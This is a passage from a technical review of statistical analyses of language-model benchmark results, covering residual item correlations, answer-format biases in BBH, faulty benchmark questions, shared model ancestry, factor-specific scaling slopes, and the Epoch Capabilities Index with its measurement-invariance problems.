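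Neither a single ability nor a simple set of subject abilities explains all the results. Models may also differ in skills used across subjects, such as recalling facts versus carrying out long calculations, which could explain the remaining results if subjects require different mixtures of the two. The study's tests could not detect such a factor because they compare only questions grouped by subject.

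### When an average hides the problem

Some checks within single benchmarks have found little correlation between items after accounting for a single ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals after a single ability has predicted the answers. Q3 averaged 0.004 for HellaSwag and 0.002 for GSM8K, and it exceeded 0.20 for about 1% of HellaSwag pairs and 0.2% of GSM8K pairs. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

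The low average residual correlations are weak evidence that little correlation remains, because they would usually be close to zero even if some items were still correlated. The ability estimate comes from the same items, so an AI model that does better than predicted on some must do worse on others. The share of item pairs with high residual correlations is more useful, but in a benchmark of 1,000 items, 1% is still about 5,000 pairs.

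Residual correlations can also cancel out when averaged. Suppose some AI models tend to answer "Yes" whatever the question. They will do well on items whose correct answer is "Yes" and badly on items whose correct answer is "No". Pairs of items with the same correct answer will have positive residual correlations and pairs with different answers will have negative ones, so the average can be near zero even though the bias is strong.

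### Shared answer formats

This happens in BBH. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 AI models from the same leaderboard on 5,761 BBH items. Its method places AI models and items on a map, with each model close to the items on which it does better than its overall performance and the items' difficulty would suggest.

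Items from the same task often split into groups by their correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's nearest neighbours all share its correct answer, yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and items with lettered options scored 0.37.

The clearest case was Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth in a chain of claims. The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores were 49% and 51%, but neither shows an ability to follow the claims. Answer patterns like these may help explain why Kearns found that model size accounted for only 12% of the variance in Web of Lies scores, the lowest figure for any BBH task.

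To find out whether scoring contributes to the pattern, Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,399 questions from BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. They kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they scored the option's letter or its full text. Grouping by correct answer was 0.09 higher when they scored letters, or 0.06 higher without one weak model. The scoring format therefore accounts for some of the residual structure, and this kind of bias could link questions across all four benchmarks.

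A preference for certain letters is at most part of the explanation. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the AI models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. The options stayed in the same order, so the AI models could have been choosing by either content or position.

Removing the estimated effect of the correct answer's category can change rankings substantially. It moved a version of Phi-3-mini from 396th to 814th and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th, although the two differed by only 14 correct answers on BBH. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. After a similar adjustment in the smaller experiment, the ranking's correlation with the one based on scoring the options' text fell from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 AI models.

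### Faulty and duplicate questions

Unexpected correlations can also help identify bad questions. Benchmark results are usually summarized in one total score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if this score contains all the information the answers provide about ability, the benchmark measures a single ability and every pair of questions should correlate positively. A question that strong AI models tend to miss and weak ones tend to get right is therefore suspect.

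Researchers calculated each question's average correlation with the others in nine benchmarks and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. At best, 84% of these had real flaws, including ambiguity, wrong answer keys and grading faults. For example, one GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to the cent.

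The 84% should be compared with the base rate of flaws, which can be high. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid when the researchers checked them, and grading faults accounted for 93% of those.

A single wrong answer key mostly lowers that item's loading. A grading fault that affects many questions acts like the hidden trait. For example, if the grader wrongly rejects prices written to the cent, AI models that write them that way lose marks on all the affected questions. Unlike most faulty items, duplicate questions correlate too strongly, so a search for low correlations will miss them. A large positive modification index may reveal them.

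Truong and colleagues also warn that valid questions can correlate negatively. If two questions require different abilities, AI models that are strong in one may be weak in the other. Deleting every suspicious question without reading it would remove evidence of other abilities and make a benchmark look more one-dimensional.

### Related AI models

Two good questions on unrelated topics can have a residual correlation if many of the AI models share an ancestor. Suppose one family makes up 20% of the table, and its base model happened to learn the answers to both questions. Models in that family get each question right 90% of the time, while other models with the same g do so 40% of the time. The two questions then correlate at 0.16 with g held fixed. If the table instead contained 54 families of equal size, and only one had learned the answers, the correlation would be about 0.02.

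*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 349 AI models on 12,032 leaderboard questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8.

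Some models with no documented shared ancestry still make very similar errors. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often on such questions, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Some of that agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

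Researchers can check whether shared ancestry explains a residual correlation by resampling whole families instead of individual AI models. If the correlation disappears in samples that leave out one family, that family probably caused it. *Spanner* (2026), which introduces a way to use models' weights to measure how closely they are related, resamples 34 lineages to calculate its confidence intervals. The leaderboard's modification indices don't account for shared ancestry, so they overstate how certain the residual correlations are.

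### Abilities that the factors miss

Some residual correlations probably reflect real abilities. A benchmark factor can't represent skills narrower than the benchmark, and BBH alone contains more than twenty tasks. The Phi and DeepSeek models with nearly equal BBH totals had very different scores on some of these tasks. Phi answered 92% of the adjective order questions correctly and DeepSeek 56%, but on geometric shapes Phi scored only 22% and DeepSeek 56% again. Each task has 250 questions, so luck can't explain gaps this large.

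Luo and colleagues also tested whether the remaining structure helps predict answers. In a separate sample of 100 AI models, they first let each model's performance vary with every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved the prediction of held-out answers in all ten trials, reducing the average error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, so the remaining patterns are more than noise.

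The remaining correlations could still reflect shared ancestry among the AI models, because the held-out answers came from the same 100 models. A stronger test would use both new model families and new questions in a different format. Broader abilities, such as the agentic skill that may explain Epoch AI's second component, need the same test, especially when one developer's models account for most of the pattern.

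## How the general and specific factors change with model size

A benchmark score can rise with model size even if the ability specific to that benchmark does not. In the nine-test example, mathematics tests load 0.8 on the general factor (g) and 0.4 on the specific factor for mathematics. Suppose each tenfold increase in parameters raises g by 1 and lowers the mathematics factor by 0.5. Mathematics scores still rise by 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations. A chart of scores against size would show steady progress, even though the larger models are worse at mathematics than their g would predict.

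If the coding factor stays the same, coding scores rise by 0.8. The lower slope for mathematics, 0.6, doesn't prove that the mathematics factor fell, because mathematics tests with a general loading of 0.6 and an unchanged specific factor would give the same slope. Researchers have to estimate a slope for each factor to find out which ones grow with model size.

### Early correlations with size

Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. The study covered 29 AI models, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension, 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning), so it can't show that size matters more for one ability than for another.

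Their analysis didn't include a general factor (g), but the correlations between its three factors imply one identical to comprehension. If that is right, and size is related only to g, then size should correlate 0.36 with reasoning and 0.30 with language modelling. The actual correlations are higher, which leaves a correlation of about 0.2 between size and the part of each ability that g doesn't explain, but this is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

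The amount of training text had almost no correlation with any factor, but it varied too little to show that training text is unimportant. Among the 19 models with known figures, it ranged only from 180 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), while parameter counts in the full sample ranged from 0.41 to 530 billion.

Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 577 AI models, excluding two very large ones. Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with g and at only 0.11 with the specific factor for reading and subject knowledge. The rank correlations were higher, at 0.62 and 0.42. The two correlations for the specific factor differ so much because its relation to size is far from linear. It rose steeply up to 10 or 15 billion parameters, then fluctuated and levelled off. The levelling off could partly be a ceiling effect, since the median model already answered 79% of the US history questions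 correctly.

Scores on g rose fastest below 10 billion parameters, stayed roughly level between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Ilić and Gignac describe this as diminishing returns. But the curve would look much the same on a linear axis for size if g rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters would then bring the same gain as going from 10 to 100 billion, which adds ten times as many parameters.

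### Observational scaling laws

Researchers who predict benchmark scores from size or compute usually fit a separate curve to each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead linked compute to a few capabilities that many benchmarks share, and called the result observational scaling laws. As Kearns describes the method, it has two equations:

capability = family slope × log(compute) + family starting level

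score = S-curve(weighted sum of capabilities + constant)

Each family of AI models has its own slope and starting level for every capability, so a family with better training data can gain more from the same compute. The weights and the constant in the second equation are specific to each benchmark and the same for all families.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities as the first three principal components of 77 AI models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all three together accounted for 96.7%. To predict performance on a harder task, they fitted the second equation to the weaker AI models and extended the curve to the stronger ones. This worked better than predicting from parameters or compute alone, even for some abilities that other researchers believed emerge suddenly at a certain size.

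However, these components are not the factors of a bifactor model. The first principal component includes some variance from specific factors, so its slope is closer to an average score's than to g's.

*Sloth*, by Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), also fits scaling laws to a small number of skills to predict many benchmarks across families. Hardy and colleagues object that its skills don't match what the benchmarks are supposed to test. A skill labelled general knowledge matters eight times as much for Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, as for MMLU-Pro, which is largely a knowledge test. A slope for "knowledge" in such a model may therefore not describe knowledge, although the mismatch doesn't make the predictions worse.

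### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that ordinary factor models and observational scaling laws both wrongly treat model size as an ability. In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, each factor equals a slope times the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. The factors then determine the scores, with some error.

Kearns fitted five factors to 19 BBH tasks and 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In some versions of the analysis, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and score. The transformed score depends on log((score − chance) / (1 − score)), where chance is the score expected from guessing. On a task with two options, an improvement from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%.

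The table compares three versions. The R² columns show how much of the variation in each factor size can predict, using an S-shaped curve.

| Scores | Size in the model | Largest factor, share of common variance | R² with size | Second factor, share of common variance | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 0.47 | 16% | 0.42 |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 0.53 | 37% | 0.37 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 0.38 | 36% | 0.55 |

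The dominant factor disappears in the second version, which transforms the scores but doesn't include size, so the transformation removed it. Kearns instead compares the first version with the third and concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. Two large factors also don't rule out g, because Kearns's five factors can correlate with one another and a higher-order g could explain those correlations. Kearns did not fit a confirmatory model that could test this.

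Adding model size to the statistical model improved its AIC and BIC, which weigh fit against the number of parameters, but slightly worsened its RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068. The better AIC and BIC show that size helps explain the scores, but they don't show that the factors were merely proxies for size.

Other results in the same study suggest that g reflects more than model size. Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores on each task and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. AI models of the same size therefore still differ in how well they do across tasks. Even if size and g were strongly correlated, g wouldn't be merely a proxy for size, since extra parameters may be one of the causes of general ability.

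Kearns also tested how well each method predicts scores on a task left out of the analysis, fitting the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and applying it to the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the structured capabilities model. Scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that size doesn't.

The advantage over principal components is much less certain. One task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of it, and Kearns found that the advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors task by task, which suits the design better, gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

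The three main factors in the structured capabilities model begin to rise at different AI model sizes. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, and the second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes. The third covers tasks that require tracking changes over many steps, and is mostly confined to the largest AI models. Kearns interprets the factors as separate capabilities that emerge in turn. They could also partly be levels of difficulty, because easy tasks distinguish between small AI models and hard ones between large AI models.

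### Where differences in leaderboard scores come from

Hardy and colleagues examined model size first using the leaderboard's ordinary benchmark scores, then using g and the specific factors. They divided the variance in benchmark scores among four sources and their combinations. The sources were the benchmark, the contributor (the account that submitted the model, with some information on whether the model was still available), the architecture, and the type of deployment, such as a chat model or a merge.

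| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment | 2% |
| Combinations of these sources | 27% |
| Remainder | 15% |

The benchmark's share mostly reflects difficulty, which raises or lowers every model's score and so doesn't affect the ranking. Excluding it raises the contributor's share to about 15%. Hardy and colleagues suggest this share reflects differences in training data, computing resources and tuning methods that the leaderboard doesn't record.

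They report that contributors mattered more than architectures no matter how they grouped the AI models. But the size of the gap is uncertain. In a Bayesian version of the analysis, the 95% intervals were 3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architectures. The interval for benchmarks was even wider, at 25% to 79%, because there were only six benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues then added the logarithm of the parameter count and let its slope vary by benchmark, contributor, architecture, deployment and their combinations. This reduced the unexplained variance by 36%. They link about 40% of the total variance to size, but this includes slopes that apply only to particular benchmarks or groups of AI models. A single slope shared by all benchmarks and models accounts for 13.5% of the total variance, or 26% of the variance that remains after excluding differences in benchmark difficulty.

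Hardy and colleagues' estimates imply that scores rise by about 11 points on average for each tenfold increase in model size. This slope varies between contexts, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative. The paper's reliability index, which is the squared average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes, is 0.53. They conclude that a single average scaling law would be misleading.

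Benchmarks account for 30% of the variation in slopes, more than any other single source, followed by contributors at 17% and architectures at 13%. But benchmarks can have different slopes even if only the general factor, g, grows with model size. If g rises by 1, the score on a test with a general loading of 0.8 rises by 0.8, and the score on one with a loading of 0.4 rises by 0.4. Scores on a test that is too hard for most models, as MATH was, may barely change until models reach a certain level.

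### A slope for each factor

In the second stage, Hardy and colleagues used a latent regression, which estimates the factors and their relation to size together. One part is a bifactor item response model like the one described earlier. The other part predicts each factor:

factor = constant + slope × log₁₀(parameters) + effects of tuning and design + contributor effect + remainder

Submissions from one account tend to resemble one another, and the contributor effect adjusts for this. Hardy and colleagues again used several hundred random samples of questions and averaged the results, giving more weight to more precise estimates. After these adjustments, contributors accounted for only 3% of the variance in the factors.

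The table gives the slopes and their published reliabilities. The last column gives the standard deviation of each slope across samples of questions, implied by its reliability.

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability of slope | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
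| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With the loadings from the nine-test example, a tenfold increase in size would raise a MATH item's underlying score by 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.4 × 0.13, or 0.89. About 94% of that rise comes from g. For MMLU-Pro the rise would be 1.05, of which 80% comes from g. A higher MATH score from a larger AI model is therefore weak evidence that size improves anything specific to mathematics.

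Hardy and colleagues conclude that scaling is a set of slopes, one for each factor, rather than a single law. They recommend that leaderboards separately report how g and each benchmark's specific factor change with size, which would be more informative than one curve for an average score. But five of the six specific slopes are close to zero, so the estimates look more like one strong trend in g and a possible second trend in MMLU-Pro's specific factor.

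They interpret the MMLU-Pro slope as evidence that size improves knowledge by more than the gain in g explains. This is plausible, since AI models with more parameters can store more facts, and Ilić and Gignac's knowledge factor also rose with size, at least among smaller AI models. But the MMLU-Pro slope varies more between samples of questions than any other in the table, and GPQA, which also requires specialist knowledge, has almost no slope of its own.

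The small slopes for GPQA and BBH describe how model size affects only what is left of each ability after accounting for g. Scores on both benchmarks still rise with size because g does. The slopes are therefore not enough to support the suggestion that reasoning gains little from size. The results are compatible with large gains in reasoning, provided that those gains also show up on the other benchmarks.

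The paper's text reports a small but significant negative relation between model size and the MuSR factor, while its table lists a slope of +0.04. With an implied spread of 0.15, the sign could easily change from one sample of questions to another. These results are not good evidence that larger AI models get worse at the reasoning specific to MuSR.

### Comparing reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97

In their abstract, Hardy and colleagues contrast a reliability of 0.53 for the slope of ordinary scores with 0.97 for the slope of g. They note in a footnote that the two reliability indices are not directly interchangeable. The indices differ enough to undermine the contrast, so it does not show that factor analysis turns an unreliable scaling law into a reliable one.

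Both indices divide a squared slope by the sum of that squared slope and a variance, but they use different variances. For ordinary scores, it is the variance between benchmarks, contributors, architectures, deployment types and their combinations. For g, it is the variance between random samples of questions, with the same AI models in every sample. The paper also describes the index for g as stability across contributors, and one of its formulas gives each contributor a separate slope. But the published code gives contributors the same slope and different average levels.

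The value of 0.97 therefore means that other questions from the same six benchmarks would give nearly the same slope for g. It does not measure differences in how fast g rises across contributors or architectures, which helped lower the other index to 0.53.

Some of the gap also follows from the definitions, because there is only one g and its slope can't differ between benchmarks. For ordinary scores, slope differences that involve benchmarks, alone or in combination with something else, make up 53% of the total. Leaving them out raises the reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70 without any factor analysis. Ordinary scores might also do well on the index used for g, because a leaderboard average already includes thousands of questions and would change little if similar ones replaced them. A fair comparison would let both slopes vary across the same contributors and architectures.

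The index is also a poor guide to how precisely a small slope is known. BBH has a reliability of 0.05 and g has 0.97, yet their slopes vary by similar amounts between samples of questions (0.22 for BBH and 0.18 for g). The index for BBH is low mainly because its slope is near zero. Reliability would be low even if such a slope were known almost exactly, so readers need the slope and its spread as well as the index.

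### Tuning and chat templates

The latent regression also estimates how types of training relate to each factor. The largest specific effect is for a variable that Hardy and colleagues label as a chat template or instruction tuning. A chat template is a fixed format that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which come from the model.

| Factor | Chat template | Chat-tuned | Pretrained only |
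|---|---|---|---|
| g | −0.22 | −1.05 | −1.19 |
| IFEval | +1.82 | −0.84 | −0.86 |
| MATH | +0.29 | −0.92 | −0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.08 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| BBH | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| GPQA | −0.66 | +0.42 | +0.14 |
| MuSR | −1.03 | +0.52 | +0.70 |

A chat template has an effect of +1.82 on the IFEval factor, with a reliability of 0.99, while a tenfold increase in size has an effect of only −0.08. The IFEval factor therefore seems to depend on tuning or format, not size. The template's effect on the MuSR factor is −1.03. Hardy and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off, in which training an AI model to follow instructions harms its ability to reason flexibly about a story. Such a trade-off would also fit their finding that most factor structures overestimated the link between the two benchmarks.

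The MuSR effect is much less stable than the IFEval one. Its reliability of 0.47 implies a spread of about 1.1 between samples of questions, as large as the effect. The average effect is clearly negative, but it would be positive in roughly one sample in six. The MuSR factor may represent slightly different abilities in different samples.

The other two columns also give reason to doubt that training explains the trade-off. Their values are best compared with each other, because every type of training in the paper has a negative coefficient for g, so the baseline must be some other category. Chat-tuned and pretrained-only models differ by only 0.02 on the IFEval factor and 0.18 on the MuSR factor, so nearly all of the apparent trade-off is associated with the template.

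Using a template changes the prompt, and it also indicates how developers trained the AI model. The template effect is clearly positive for two factors, IFEval and MATH, whose benchmarks require AI models to write out their answers. It is negative or close to zero for the other four, whose benchmarks are multiple choice. The template may help AI models write a suitable answer but interfere with how they choose between listed options. Testing the same AI models with and without the template would separate its effect from that of training. The regression can't do this well, because chat-tuned AI models are also the most likely to use a template.

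Burnell and colleagues had already found that instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50). The negative correlation makes sense, since tuning an AI model to answer questions moves it away from predicting ordinary text. But five of the eight instruction-tuned models in the sample belong to OpenAI's InstructGPT series, so these correlations could largely reflect how OpenAI trained that series.

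### Parameters are not compute

These slopes all describe change with parameter count, which is only one part of training compute. The leaderboard regression omits the other part, the amount of training text, so the slope for g can't show how much extra compute improves capability.

Parameter count can be misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each piece of text. In Hardy and colleagues' regression, these models have a g 0.84 lower than that of otherwise similar models with the same total number of parameters. The slope is 1.05 per tenfold increase in parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model has the g expected of an ordinary model about one-sixth its size.

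The data are also observational, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge. Developers choose which sizes to build, and those with large budgets may also have better data and more experienced staff. The regression adjusts for average differences between contributors but not for architecture or model generation. If newer designs are better at any given size and tend to be smaller, the estimated slope will be too low. It will be too high if the better designs are mostly large.

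In one of the paper's charts, the relation between an AI model's size and its g looks stronger when the bifactor model includes the regression than when it doesn't. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise. But the regression uses size to help estimate each AI model's g, which itself produces some of the increase.

The specific slopes are also uncertain because growth in all the specific factors at once can look the same as growth in g. Real items have more varied loadings than the nine-test example, which helps separate the two kinds of growth, but four of the six specific factors had reliabilities below 0.30. Repeating the analysis with new samples of questions wouldn't reveal an error in how it divides growth between g and the specific factors, because the same assumptions apply every time.

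Comparing models within a family would remove some of this uncertainty. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained on similar data with similar methods, so differences between them have fewer possible causes. Ruan and colleagues already give each family its own slope in their equations. With a bifactor version, researchers would estimate separate slopes for g and the specific factors within each family, then check whether the slopes agree.

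## Capability indices and trends over time

Most public claims about AI progress describe how capability changes with release date rather than model size. Charting this over several years requires a scale that lasts longer than any one benchmark, because the best models eventually score close to 100% on a benchmark, which can then no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 to address this problem. The index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into a single number for each model.

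### How the index joins old and new tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind the index:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, the same rise in score requires a smaller increase in capability.

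AI models that take both an old test and a new one make it possible to place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, and model B scores 88% on it but only 27% on a new, harder test. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%. If both slopes are 1, B is two units above A, the new test's difficulty is one unit above B, and C is one unit above that difficulty. So C is four units above A in capability, although A and C never took the same test.

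Ho and colleagues jointly estimated a capability for each of 179 AI models and a difficulty and slope for each of 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They chose the estimates that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend over time isn't built in.

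The zero point and unit size of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its published index. Ho and colleagues placed the same two models 0.84 units apart, so one of their units is roughly 24 index points.

Statistically, this is a one-factor model with an S-shaped curve, in which capability is the factor and the slope acts as the loading. It has no specific factors, so it treats everything else that affects a score as error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really a single number, and say they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

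The simplification can distort the links between tests. Suppose the new test in the example is a coding test and B is unusually good at coding, so it scores 50% instead of 27%. The fit then places the new test's difficulty at B's ability, two units above A, and C ends up three units above A instead of four, although neither A nor C has changed. Such errors partly average out when many models link the tests, but not if most of those models have the same strength.

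### Where one number predicts badly

When Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the real ones, R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore accounts for most of the variation in scores on a typical well-covered benchmark. As earlier sections explained, a high R² is easier to get when the sample includes both weak and strong models.

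Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, the predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A bifactor model could represent this pattern with specific factors for coding and vision. The pattern also resembles Epoch AI's second component, and Ho and colleagues treat it as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on multimodal tasks.

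Epoch AI describes the index as a measure of broad capability, similar to an IQ test, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. That is a reasonable description of a one-factor score. Because such a score includes some of the specific factors' contributions, a rise in the index isn't necessarily a rise in g.

### When the mix of tests changes

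In the nine-test example, suppose that g and the specific factor for coding each grow by 1 a year, while the specific factors for mathematics and instruction following stay flat. Coding scores then rise by 1.2 a year, with 0.8 from g and 0.4 from the coding factor, and the other scores rise by 0.8.

Suppose an index is a weighted average of test scores in three domains, and scores rise by 1.2 a year in coding and 0.8 a year in each of the other two. With equal weights, the index rises by (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.93, a year. If coding tests come to carry two-thirds of the weight and the other two domains share the rest, the index rises by 2/3 × 1.2 + 1/3 × 0.8, or 1.07, a year. The trend looks 14% faster, though the abilities are growing at the same rates as before.

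Developers and evaluators rarely run old AI models on new tests, so the early part of the line depends mostly on the old mix of tests and the later part on the new one. A change of tests can therefore look like an acceleration. If they had run every model on every test, the new weights would apply to the old models too, and the whole line would become steeper without bending.

The index can shift towards coding without anyone at Epoch AI deciding to give coding more weight. In the least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to the square of the steepness of the benchmark's score curve at that capability. The steepness is slope × p × (1 − p), where slope is the benchmark's slope parameter and p is the model's predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model scores 50% has about 28 times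 as much influence as one on which it scores 95%. As models improve, they approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, so influence moves to newer ones. If the newer ones mostly test coding, the index shifts towards coding.

Influence also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same.

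Refitting the model 100 times, each time without a random set of benchmarks, gave a median rise in the best models' capability of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The rise was 0.55 with every benchmark included, so the upward trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But random omission leaves the mix of domains about the same on average, so it can't detect the effect of a gradual shift in that mix towards coding. An index with fixed weights for each domain would be a better check.

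### Measurement invariance

A trend line also assumes that the scale measures the same thing in the earlier and later periods, which psychologists call measurement invariance. For a factor model, this means that the same tests depend on the same factors in both periods, that the loadings are equal, and that two AI models with the same standing on every factor have the same expected score on each test, regardless of when they were released.

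Suppose the general loading of the coding tests falls from 0.8 in 2023 to 0.5 in 2026 because some developers now train heavily for coding and others don't. An AI model with a g of 1 and average specific factors should then score 0.5 on those tests. An analyst who still used the old loading would underestimate its g at 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63. Leaked questions instead make progress look too large, because newer models score higher on the leaked tests than older models with the same abilities.

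Ho and colleagues looked for signs of the second problem by estimating capabilities once from benchmarks that major developers report in their own publications and once from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units (about 3 index points) higher on the reported benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size (average p = 0.22). This is mildly reassuring, although they counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if just one of eight developers had ever published a score on it, which is a crude way to find the tests that developers train for.

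Krakauer comes closest to testing whether the general factor itself has changed. The table shows the results for the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems).

| Period | AI models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
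| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 64% in the last row is close to what four models with random scores would give. The two middle periods have more models, but still so few that the apparent fall between them could easily be chance. A single correlation of 0.90 across eight models has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 across seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96.

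Correlations could also be lower because of a ceiling effect. As Krakauer notes, a test loses its power to distinguish between models as the best ones approach full marks. The remaining score differences are mostly noise, which lowers correlations even if g has not changed.

Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue above 1 in the first and last periods, which would suggest a second factor, but the first period's value of 1.24 can't be right. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, and a first component with 79% of it leaves only 0.84 for all the others. The error probably comes from dividing by the number of models when standardising the scores and by one less when calculating the correlations, which makes a large difference with only three models. The same correction lowers the last period's value from 1.88 to 1.41, which is still above 1 but means little with four models.

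When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variance, and each test's weight stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. This is weaker evidence of invariance than it looks, because every step keeps all the old models, and the gap between old and new models dominates the correlations. Also, any four tests that all correlate strongly with one another will get weights close to 0.5, whatever they measure.

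The first component moved more in a version with GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, turning by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. But removing only DeepSeek V3 from the final sample turns it by 5.6 degrees, so the movement is probably due more to one unusual model than to a new period.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five tests and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general factor. But the average has to be close to −0.25, because when the weights are nearly equal, removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five residuals then add up to about zero, so a high residual on one test must be offset by low ones on others.

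Among the positive pairs, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The first pair might reflect hard reasoning and the second routine execution. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Each period has at most eight models, which is too few to tell whether the abilities became less correlated or the estimates are just unstable.

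One of Krakauer's results supports a general factor that reflects more than the passage of time. Removing each test's linear trend over time lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so models that were ahead of their time on one test still tended to be ahead on the others. Zhu found the same pattern in a larger sample. But neither result tests invariance. To do that, researchers would need scores on the same questions from many more models in each period, and would then check whether one set of loadings fits both periods.

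### A scale with no natural unit

Even if the tests and loadings never changed, it would be hard to say how much faster AI was improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that claims about speed need a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same change in temperature. A benchmark can usually show that one AI model is better than another, but not that the gap between them is twice as large as some other gap.

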